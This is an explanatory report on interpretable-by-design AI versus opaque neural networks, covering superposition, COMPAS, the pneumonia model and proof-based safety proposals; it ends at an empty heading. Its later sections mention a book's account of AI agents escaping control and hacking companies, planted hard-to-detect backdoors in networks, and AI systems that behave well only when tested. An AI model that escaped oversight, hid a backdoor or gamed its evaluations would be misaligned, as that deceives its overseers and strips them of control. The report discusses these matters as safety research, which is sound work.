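# Interpretable-by-design AI versus large opaque models, and what counts as understanding a model's internals

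## Why trained models are hard to read, and what "interpretable" means

Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow how an AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks that nobody programmed line by line, and their makers cannot fully explain what goes on inside them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Some want AI designed so that people can follow it. Others accept systems that nobody can follow yet, because those systems work best or because these researchers expect to decipher them later. The disagreement is partly about technical facts and partly a result of people using "interpretable" to mean several different things.

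### How training sets the parameters

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by another number, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. Training adjusts these multipliers and constants, which are called the network's parameters, or weights. A language model is a neural network for text. It takes a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer.

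Training starts from random parameters. The software runs the model on an example and computes the loss, a number measuring how wrong the prediction was. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The software then uses calculus to find which way to nudge each parameter to lower the loss, and nudges them all at once. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters, using examples of good answers or rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks approve.

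Nobody enters rules about grammar or medicine into a model. Developers design the rules of training, but not the behaviours that emerge from it, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

Those mechanisms can be odd in ways that a high test score would not reveal. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Image models have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

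### Opacity and secrecy

A model can be hard to understand even when its parameters are public. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of its flagship model for anyone to download (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The download page lists 2.8 trillion of them (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), which would take a person nearly 89,000 years to read at one per second.

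Apart from their size, trained models are hard to read because their parameters can't be interpreted one at a time. A parameter sets how strongly one neuron's activity counts towards another's, but what either activity stands for depends on all the parameters around it. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and record every intermediate number. This record of billions of multiplications is a correct and complete account of how the output arose. But it doesn't show what people usually want to know when they ask why the model gave that output, such as which facts in the input mattered and what the model would do in a case that nobody has run. In the rest of this report, a model is opaque when people can inspect its parameters but cannot work out from them the reasons for an output.

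A model can also be unreadable for a duller reason, which is that its owner will not show it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates two kinds of "black box": functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and functions that a company keeps private. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be private without being very complicated. Its maker, Northpointe, documented the form of the score for violent reoffending, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce. With numbered weights, it comes to

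$$\text{score} = -w_1 \cdot \text{age} - w_2 \cdot \text{age at first arrest} + w_3 \cdot \text{violence} + w_4 \cdot \text{vocation/education} + w_5 \cdot \text{noncompliance}$$

where the last three inputs are sub-scores for the defendant's history of violence, work and schooling, and history of noncompliance. That is five multiplications and some adding up. But Northpointe does not disclose the weights, or how the answers to its 137-variable questionnaire turn into sub-scores. If it did, a defendant could check the result by hand. As things stand, outsiders cannot even confirm that the formula is right. When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the scores from Florida court data, the scores did not seem to fall in a straight line with age, as the documented formula requires.

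So publishing COMPAS would largely fix the problem with it, but publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro has done little to make that model easier to understand. Many commercial models are both secret and opaque, so it is easy to mistake a call for openness for a call for interpretability. Secrecy can also encourage opacity. As Rudin points out, a firm has a reason to complicate a simple formula, because outsiders could reverse-engineer it.

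### Superposition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is why the natural way to read a network, finding out what makes each neuron active and labeling it, fails for many neurons, though it works for some. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons are the wrong units to divide a network into, and that whole layers are no better.

The best-known explanation is superposition. A feature is a pattern inside a model that stands for something, such as "inside a quotation". If every feature had its own neuron, a layer could hold no more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks can exceed this limit by giving each feature a direction, a particular mixture of activity across several neurons.

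Three features in two neurons are enough to see how it works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse this case. Treat the activity of the two neurons as a point on a plane, with negative values allowed, and give the features three arrows of length 1, each at 120° to the others:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

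Suppose that only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The neurons then hold (1, 0). To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching entry of that feature's arrow and adds the two products. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. The negative readings are interference, which arises because the arrows are not at right angles. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the interference and leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. The same method works when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present.

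The first neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two, so no single label fits it, even though the layer as a whole stores all three features cleanly.

The arrangement fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, each reads back at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), the same values as when no feature is present, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

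Superposition therefore helps when features are rare. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for an even smaller case, with two features and one neuron, where each feature is present independently with probability $p$. If the neuron represents one feature and ignores the other, the average squared error is $p$. If it stores one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, the average squared error is $2p^2$, since errors occur only when both features are present. When each feature is present one time in a hundred, the two errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Most of what a language model might need to represent (Hebrew, DNA sequences, legal boilerplate) is absent from most passages, so training should strongly favor packing features together.

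Training does produce such arrangements, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Wide layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

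Elhage and colleagues were themselves very unsure how far the toy results carry over to real networks. Mixed-meaning neurons also do not prove superposition. In a simple counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features start with one neuron each, and both arrows are then rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the arrows are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other. Anyone trying to read the network still faces much the same problem, because the meaningful directions do not line up with the neurons. In a real network, researchers do not know the arrows in advance and have to estimate them, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time.

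### Three senses of "interpretable"

For contrast, here is an entire machine-learned model that Rudin presents as a substitute for COMPAS. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years.

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

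Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. A small neural network for the same decision could take the same three inputs (age, sex and prior offences) and pass them through two layers of fifty neurons to a single output. It would have 2,801 parameters, far fewer than a language model.

It seems obvious that the rule list is interpretable and the network is not, but the reason can be explained in several ways. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for using the word "interpretability" as if everyone agreed on its meaning, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

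A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation from input to prediction. Anyone can run the rule list from memory after a minute's study. The network needs 2,700 multiplications per defendant, which would take a working day at ten seconds each. Someone who finished them would have the right output but no idea of the reason for it. Lipton also notes that a large model can take little work to run. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, too many to keep in mind, but any single case passes through only a few.

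*Decomposability* is the weaker requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. Each line of the rule list has one, as long as the reader remembers that it applies only to people whom no earlier line covers. The network's inputs are as easy to explain as the rule list's, but its 2,801 parameters are not, and superposition is one reason its neurons might not be either.

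*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure and not the finished model. An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other rule list scores better on this measure, and Rudin reports that it did so for the Florida data in under a minute. Training a neural network provides no such proof. A different random start generally leads to different parameters, and Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

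Later writers have kept the labels but sometimes changed their meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models under the same three headings, but counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, that definition would include Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lipton's definition is more useful because it separates how a model came about from whether anyone may look at it.

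Lipton warned against assuming that rules and linear models (weighted sums, like the COMPAS formula) are interpretable and networks are opaque. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact network may well be easier to understand. A linear model's weights also don't necessarily mean what they appear to mean. Vaccination can come out as raising or lowering the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Weights are even harder to interpret when inputs overlap. If two inputs nearly always have the same value, ten times the first minus nine times the second gives almost the same predictions as half of each, but the second input has a negative weight in one formula and a positive weight in the other. In a model with five thousand inputs that overlap in this way, the weights don't show how much each input matters.

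For this reason, "interpretable by design" has to refer to what the designers did, not to a family of models. It covers models built or trained under constraints meant to let people follow specified parts of how the models work. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition is possible. The useful constraint may be a limit on the number of rules in one field and a physical law in another. Models range from those a person can grasp whole to those under one light restriction, such as a rule that predicted risk must never fall as some input rises.

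### Explaining a model after the fact

All three of Lipton's senses are about the model or its training. Post-hoc interpretation instead tries to extract useful information from a finished model that was trained without regard to being explained. For the imaginary arrest network, an analyst might change a defendant's age from 19 to 30 while keeping everything else fixed to see whether the prediction flips. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, fit a simple model that imitates the network near one case, list the training examples that the network treats as most similar, or train another model to put reasons into words.

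For Lipton, the advantage of this approach is that it doesn't sacrifice predictive performance. But the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it may not match what the model computes or correctly predict what happens when someone alters the model. Lipton describes a system in which one network was trained to play a game and another was trained on human players' explanations to explain the first network's moves. The explanations could sound plausible without describing how the first network chose its moves. The rule list can't have this problem because its three lines are both the model and the explanation.

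People who accept these distinctions still draw four different conclusions. Rudin holds that decisions about people's liberty, health or credit should come from models that those affected can read, and that in these fields such models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones. Some people who worry about the safety of very powerful AI go further and want engineers to build it only from parts they already understand, because nobody can vouch for a machine whose workings are unknown. Advocates of scale reply that AI's capabilities have come from training large models on vast data, and that demanding transparency may, as Lipton suspected in 2016, rule out any system that can match people at complex tasks. Others would train the opaque model first and analyze its internals afterwards, encouraged by results such as Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split a layer of 512 neurons into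 more than 4,000 features that represent things like DNA sequences and legal language.

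## The case for interpretable models in decisions about people

Rudin is concerned with decisions such as who gets bail, a loan or a hospital bed. For these, a model computes a risk from a table of easily named facts, such as age, prior arrests, debts and blood pressure. Rudin holds that readable models usually do as well as opaque ones on such tables. If she is right, anyone who uses an opaque model needs some other justification. People commonly answer that a second program can explain what the opaque model did, and Rudin devotes much of her case to criticizing such programs.

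### Why approximate explanations mislead

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation matched the original on every input, a court or bank could use it instead. So if the original does anything the imitation can't, the imitation must be wrong about some cases. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the imitation misdescribes the original's decision for one person in ten, and Rudin concludes that nobody can then trust either model.

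That conclusion is a little too strong. Anyone who can run both models on a particular person can check whether their outputs agree, and discard the explanation if they don't. But agreement doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because two models can reach the same output from different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and doesn't use race. In the US data she has worked with, both inputs are correlated with race. A fairly accurate imitation could therefore use race instead, and give a judge the false explanation that the model predicted this defendant's arrest because he is black. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) classes such an imitation as a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that it describes one way the opaque model might work, but not necessarily the way it does.

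Saliency maps explain a network's output by highlighting the parts of an image that matter. They are not false, but they leave out nearly everything, including what the network does with those parts. Rudin shows two such maps for one picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

An explanation tool is also one more piece of software that can go wrong. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this "double trouble", because users now depend on two models that are bound to disagree somewhere. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a small example from testing LIME, a tool for explaining single predictions. The obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, so factors that raised a prediction seemed to lower it. The team caught the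 mistake during development and wrote an automatic check for it.

### ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS

The best-known dispute over an explanation of this kind concerns COMPAS, the risk score whose maker keeps its weights secret. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of scores from Broward County, Florida. Reporters matched the scores with court records to see who was charged again within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. Overall the score was right about equally often for both groups, 63 per cent of the time for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

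ProPublica then modelled COMPAS itself. It fitted a formula to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score, based on race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and later reoffending. With the other factors held fixed, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

Rudin objects to this second step. ProPublica's formula imitates COMPAS, and its race term may be making up for something else the formula gets wrong, probably age. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands, so its formula treats a 19-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw COMPAS score for general reoffending falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, and by only 0.021 a year after 50. If black defendants within a band tend to be younger, the formula's race term will include the effect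 of that age difference.

To estimate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues took the lowest COMPAS score at each age, reasoning that nothing else had added to these people's scores. They subtracted the resulting curve from everybody's score and tried to use criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best method only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

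This is a better but still incomplete imitation of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the twelve questions on work and schooling or the ten on substance abuse, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. The objection also doesn't affect ProPublica's error rates, which can be calculated by comparing scores with later arrests, without knowing how COMPAS works. Rudin and colleagues respond to the error rates separately, by arguing that a model using only age comes out as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure.

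Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered, "It is an equation!" in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They also gave ProPublica some credit for publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaws in its analysis.

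### Wrong answers on the form

Glenn Rodríguez went to prison in New York at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but in July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

On question 19 of the New York form, the evaluator answers whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) recounts how he worked out how much that answer had affected his score. He compared results with other inmates and found one whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed from yes to no, and his score dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. The evaluator agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change,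 but nobody reran the assessment. He still had the same score when he went back to the board in January 2017, but this time the board released him.

Rudin cites cases like this as evidence of typing errors, which isn't quite right here, since the evaluator was answering a question of opinion. Her general point about errors is a matter of arithmetic. If each entry on a form has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is

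$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

The company, equivant, disputes the figure of 130 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk score uses six, and that most of the questionnaire assesses people's needs. Six inputs would reduce the chance of a faulty form to 6 per cent. But equivant may be counting each sub-score as one input. Rudin and colleagues find that the score for violent reoffending draws on up to 26 of the questions, which gives a 23 per cent chance, still high but far lower than Rudin first suggested.

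Some scores in the Florida data look wrong. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, had the lowest possible score for violence. Because the calculation is secret, Rudin and colleagues couldn't determine whether this score was a mistake.

People can still enter the wrong facts into a readable model. Rudin and colleagues themselves describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. But a short public formula has fewer entries to check, and it lets the person concerned see how much each one matters.

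### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a US project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

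The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatics who needed that care.

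The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to find out what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, but in the form of one negative weight that anybody could change.

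Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, with records of 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. Their model has the form

$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where $g$ converts the risk to a scale on which contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and a doctor can look at it as a graph. Each $f_{jk}$ is a heat map for a pair of facts. The whole model has 56 such pictures, and it was at least as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. Asthma again came out as lowering risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* is that the 1990s network had probably learned about chest pain too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not.

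This is the best evidence for Rudin's view that opacity hides faults in data, though nobody examined the network to confirm what it had learned. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because those asthmatics would have gone to intensive care as well. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know what happens without it, which the data do not record. The researchers could therefore find the faulty asthma term by reading the model, but they needed medical knowledge to correct its value. Setting the term to zero, one of the repairs they suggest, only stops the model from predicting a lower risk because a patient has asthma.

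### Partial explanations

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong somewhere applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan but would have approved it if her debts had been $1,000 lower. This statement concerns only two inputs, so the bank can check it by running the model twice, once with her actual debts and once with the lower figure. If the model refuses the first and approves the second, the statement is exactly true, however opaque the model is.

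Rudin argues that these "counterfactual" explanations are insufficient, because the smallest change that would flip the decision may differ from person to person, and knowing it doesn't help an official weigh facts that the model never saw. She also suggests calling imitation models "summaries of predictions", which she thinks would mislead people less. That leaves room for a partial explanation that is open about what it omits, such as a note to judges that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

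Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what someone needs to find out. Rodríguez wanted to know whether a "no" on question 19 would lower his score. Rerunning COMPAS with that answer would have settled this, even if COMPAS had been a large neural network. The pneumonia researchers were worried about patterns nobody had thought to ask about, so they needed to look through the entire model.

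*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* offers some evidence for the other side. The researchers built predictors from the explanations and measured how much less accurate they were than the opaque model. The difference was small on their datasets, and they conclude that an opaque model with explanations loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown. This is a fair reply to the claim that explanations are generally worthless, but it is less reassuring about a case like asthma, because errors on a small group of patients barely affect average accuracy.

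### What the law requires

Existing law mostly requires partial explanations. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low, and the official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. The lender doesn't have to disclose its formula or use one that people can understand.

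The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. Rudin complained that any explanation owed under the regulation might not have to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court also held that handing over a complex formula does not meet this duty.

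Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list. Most of the Act's duties on such systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like credit scoring.

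### Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin proposes a stricter rule. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. She counts secret models as black boxes along with opaque ones, so the rule would bar COMPAS, because the three-line rule list is about as accurate.

Rudin thinks only policy can bring this about, because the market rewards the opposite. A company can license a secret score, but has no obvious way to charge for a three-line model that a judge could memorise. It also bears little of the harm when a prediction is wrong. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter. Its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders had no way to learn why. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum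 for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

Sellers sometimes argue that keeping a model secret stops people from gaming it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because raising it should require a real improvement, such as becoming more creditworthy. This reply works for debts and prior convictions, but less well for the COMPAS question about how hard a defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. A defendant who knows the weights can lie in answering it, so Rudin would presumably drop the question.

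Defining "equally well" is a harder problem. In the same 2026 evaluation of explanation methods, the opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable one 0.900. A regulator would have to decide whether that gap justifies using the opaque model, and the answer might differ between parole and cancer screening. The question also arises in Rudin's own work. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her keynote that April, describes how her team studied an opaque model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. They found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around that signal. The simpler model performed nearly as well, but a strict reading of the rule would still let a hospital keep the opaque one.

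Somebody also has to look for the interpretable model, and a seller has little reason to search hard for a rival that would disqualify its own product. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Sellers could still do the comparison poorly, but critics could try to improve on the published figure. The weaker rule also lets the buyer decide how large a gap in accuracy is acceptable. It looks like the more workable of the two, at least as a start.

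Rudin still makes the main argument, but she limits its scope. In the April keynote she maintained that where outcomes are uncertain, as in lending and criminal justice, defaulting to black boxes is unjustified when interpretable models do just as well. In an August interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she accepted black boxes for advertising, where mistakes matter little, and for outlining organs in medical scans, where a person can correct the result. She also said that "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows yet what interpretability would mean for them.

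## The case that safe AI must be built from parts we understand

Rudin's argument depends on finding a readable model that does about as well as the opaque one. A second argument for readable AI concerns systems that may become more capable than people. Its supporters think people should build such systems only from parts they understand, even if the systems would be weaker or take much longer to build.

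Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the early 2000s that AI smarter than people could wipe out humanity. In 2022 he complained about AI made of huge matrices of inscrutable numbers, and doubted that humans could align it, meaning make it reliably pursue what its makers intend. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

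The older hope of building AI from parts we understand didn't require people to read everything the AI knew, which critics say would be impossible for any capable AI, whatever form its knowledge took. Researchers imagined an AI with separate parts. One would turn observations into beliefs, stored in a known format and updated by a known rule. Another would choose actions, and a third would hold the goal, as a formula for scoring outcomes. There might be billions of beliefs, but people would understand the machinery that used them. They could prove theorems about that machinery, for example that an AI rewriting its own code would keep its original goal.

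In a language model, by contrast, the same parameters store facts and determine decisions, and nobody knows how to separate the decision-making and connect it to different facts. Even in a modular design, a goal such as keeping humans safe has to refer to whatever represents "humans" among the AI's beliefs, so people would need to find that representation and check that it matches what they mean by the word. A strange belief can also change how an AI pursues a harmless goal. An AI that only wants paperclips might do almost anything if it believed it was in a simulation whose operators would make paperclips in return.

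### Restricting how things are built

The case for understood parts uses an analogy to computer security. In a 2025 online discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint, one defender argued that people make complex products secure by restricting how they build them, and that building something by arbitrary methods and securing it afterwards rarely works. Proving that software is secure can be fairly easy if programmers use a language designed for proofs and keep to well-understood patterns. It may be infeasible for an arbitrary program found on the internet, which a large neural network more closely resembles.

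The defender's example was the Collatz conjecture. It concerns a process that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and at the time of the exchange nobody had proved it. A program that nobody designed with proof in mind might contain many processes like this, so the defender wanted construction methods that never produce them.

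The example drew a correction because its first wording wrongly implied that mathematicians could prove nothing interesting about the process. They have proved that, for all sufficiently large $n$, at least $n^{0.84}$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$ reach 1. Computers have also checked every starting number up to $2^{71}$, which includes every positive integer that fits in 64 bits. The defender accepted the correction and said the point was how much effort it takes to prove simple-looking things.

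The corrected argument is weaker because it now depends on which property someone needs to prove. The computer check would be enough for a programmer who only handles 64-bit starting numbers. Someone who needs every number to reach 1 couldn't rely on the $n^{0.84}$ result, because $n^{0.84}$ shrinks towards zero as a share of the numbers up to $n$.

Another participant suggested backdoors as a better example. A programmer who writes a program alone knows that it has no deliberate backdoor, but someone who downloads it can hardly rule one out. The same problem applies to neural networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites work on planting backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The participant also objected to describing the training method as unknown. The method is public and fairly simple, but it has no known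 property that guarantees the security of the models it produces.

Restricted construction has worked for ordinary software. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA tested systems containing formally verified components, which come with machine-checked proofs that they meet a specification. The systems withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But people wrote those components by hand. Proving has also scaled poorly with system size, as Ammann acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI*.

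### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, wanted to apply the restriction to general-purpose AI. Its paper *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would copy the steps of human reasoning without copying the brain. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Engineers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was, much as programmers in the language Rust use a keyword to mark code that lacks the usual memory guarantees.

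Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes how people would break a task into explicit steps. Users could read and edit the steps, and language models trained for narrow jobs would carry out some of them. To assess a loan, for instance, a model might extract the applicant's debts from bank statements, and ordinary code would then add them up and compare the total with a limit. People would understand the workflow, but the small models inside it would still be learned and opaque.

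Conjecture hoped that this would keep systems within roughly human abilities and prevent them from becoming dangerous without anyone noticing. People had discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only long after its release. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compared AI development to working on Oracle's database. According to a former Oracle programmer, the code was so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests and dealing with thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour think AI is worse, because Oracle's programmers could at least test one piece of the code by itself.

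The plan's obvious weakness was that a readable description of a step doesn't guarantee that the model carrying it out does only what the description says. Conjecture also withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders couldn't check whether the limits on the system's abilities would hold. Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower and compared it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than the later, self-taught AlphaZero.

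In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending. A ControlAI profile, *Connor Leahy*, lists him as the group's US executive director, working on policy.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, "Guaranteed Safe AI", allows the AI itself to stay opaque but adds three components around it. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For an AI running a power grid, the world model would cover how electricity flows and equipment fails, and the specification might cap the yearly chance of a blackout.

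Proponents want proofs because testing can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is especially weak against a system that can detect tests and behaves well only during them.

A proof of this kind is only as good as the world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that the verifier has proved the AI safe for $n$ steps. In the real world, the chance that the AI stays safe is then at least

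$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Over 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000 guarantees a 99 per cent chance of no failure, but an $\varepsilon$ of one in 1,000 guarantees only a 37 per cent chance.

People therefore need to be able to check the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. An opaque learned simulator is near the bottom. Learned models of cause and effect that people test against existing scientific theories rank higher, and models that experts have audited in full rank higher still. Specifications have a similar ranking. One of its middle levels is a specification written in logic that relies on a neural network to recognise what its terms refer to, so a component that people are supposed to understand can still contain an opaque learned part.

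Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They would instead have the model list possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. A self-driving car's world model could let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to running speed, and the verifier would have to show that the car avoids the pedestrian in every case. This keeps the model readable, but the car may have to drive very slowly.

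Some critics think the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That is true, but the AI's own model could be opaque, so the answer doesn't show that a readable model could be accurate enough. Their better answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down.

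Specifications already exist for narrow jobs such as keeping robots from colliding, but nobody has a comparable one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require reading its beliefs, which brings back the original problem of understanding a model's internals.

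### Learning a readable world model

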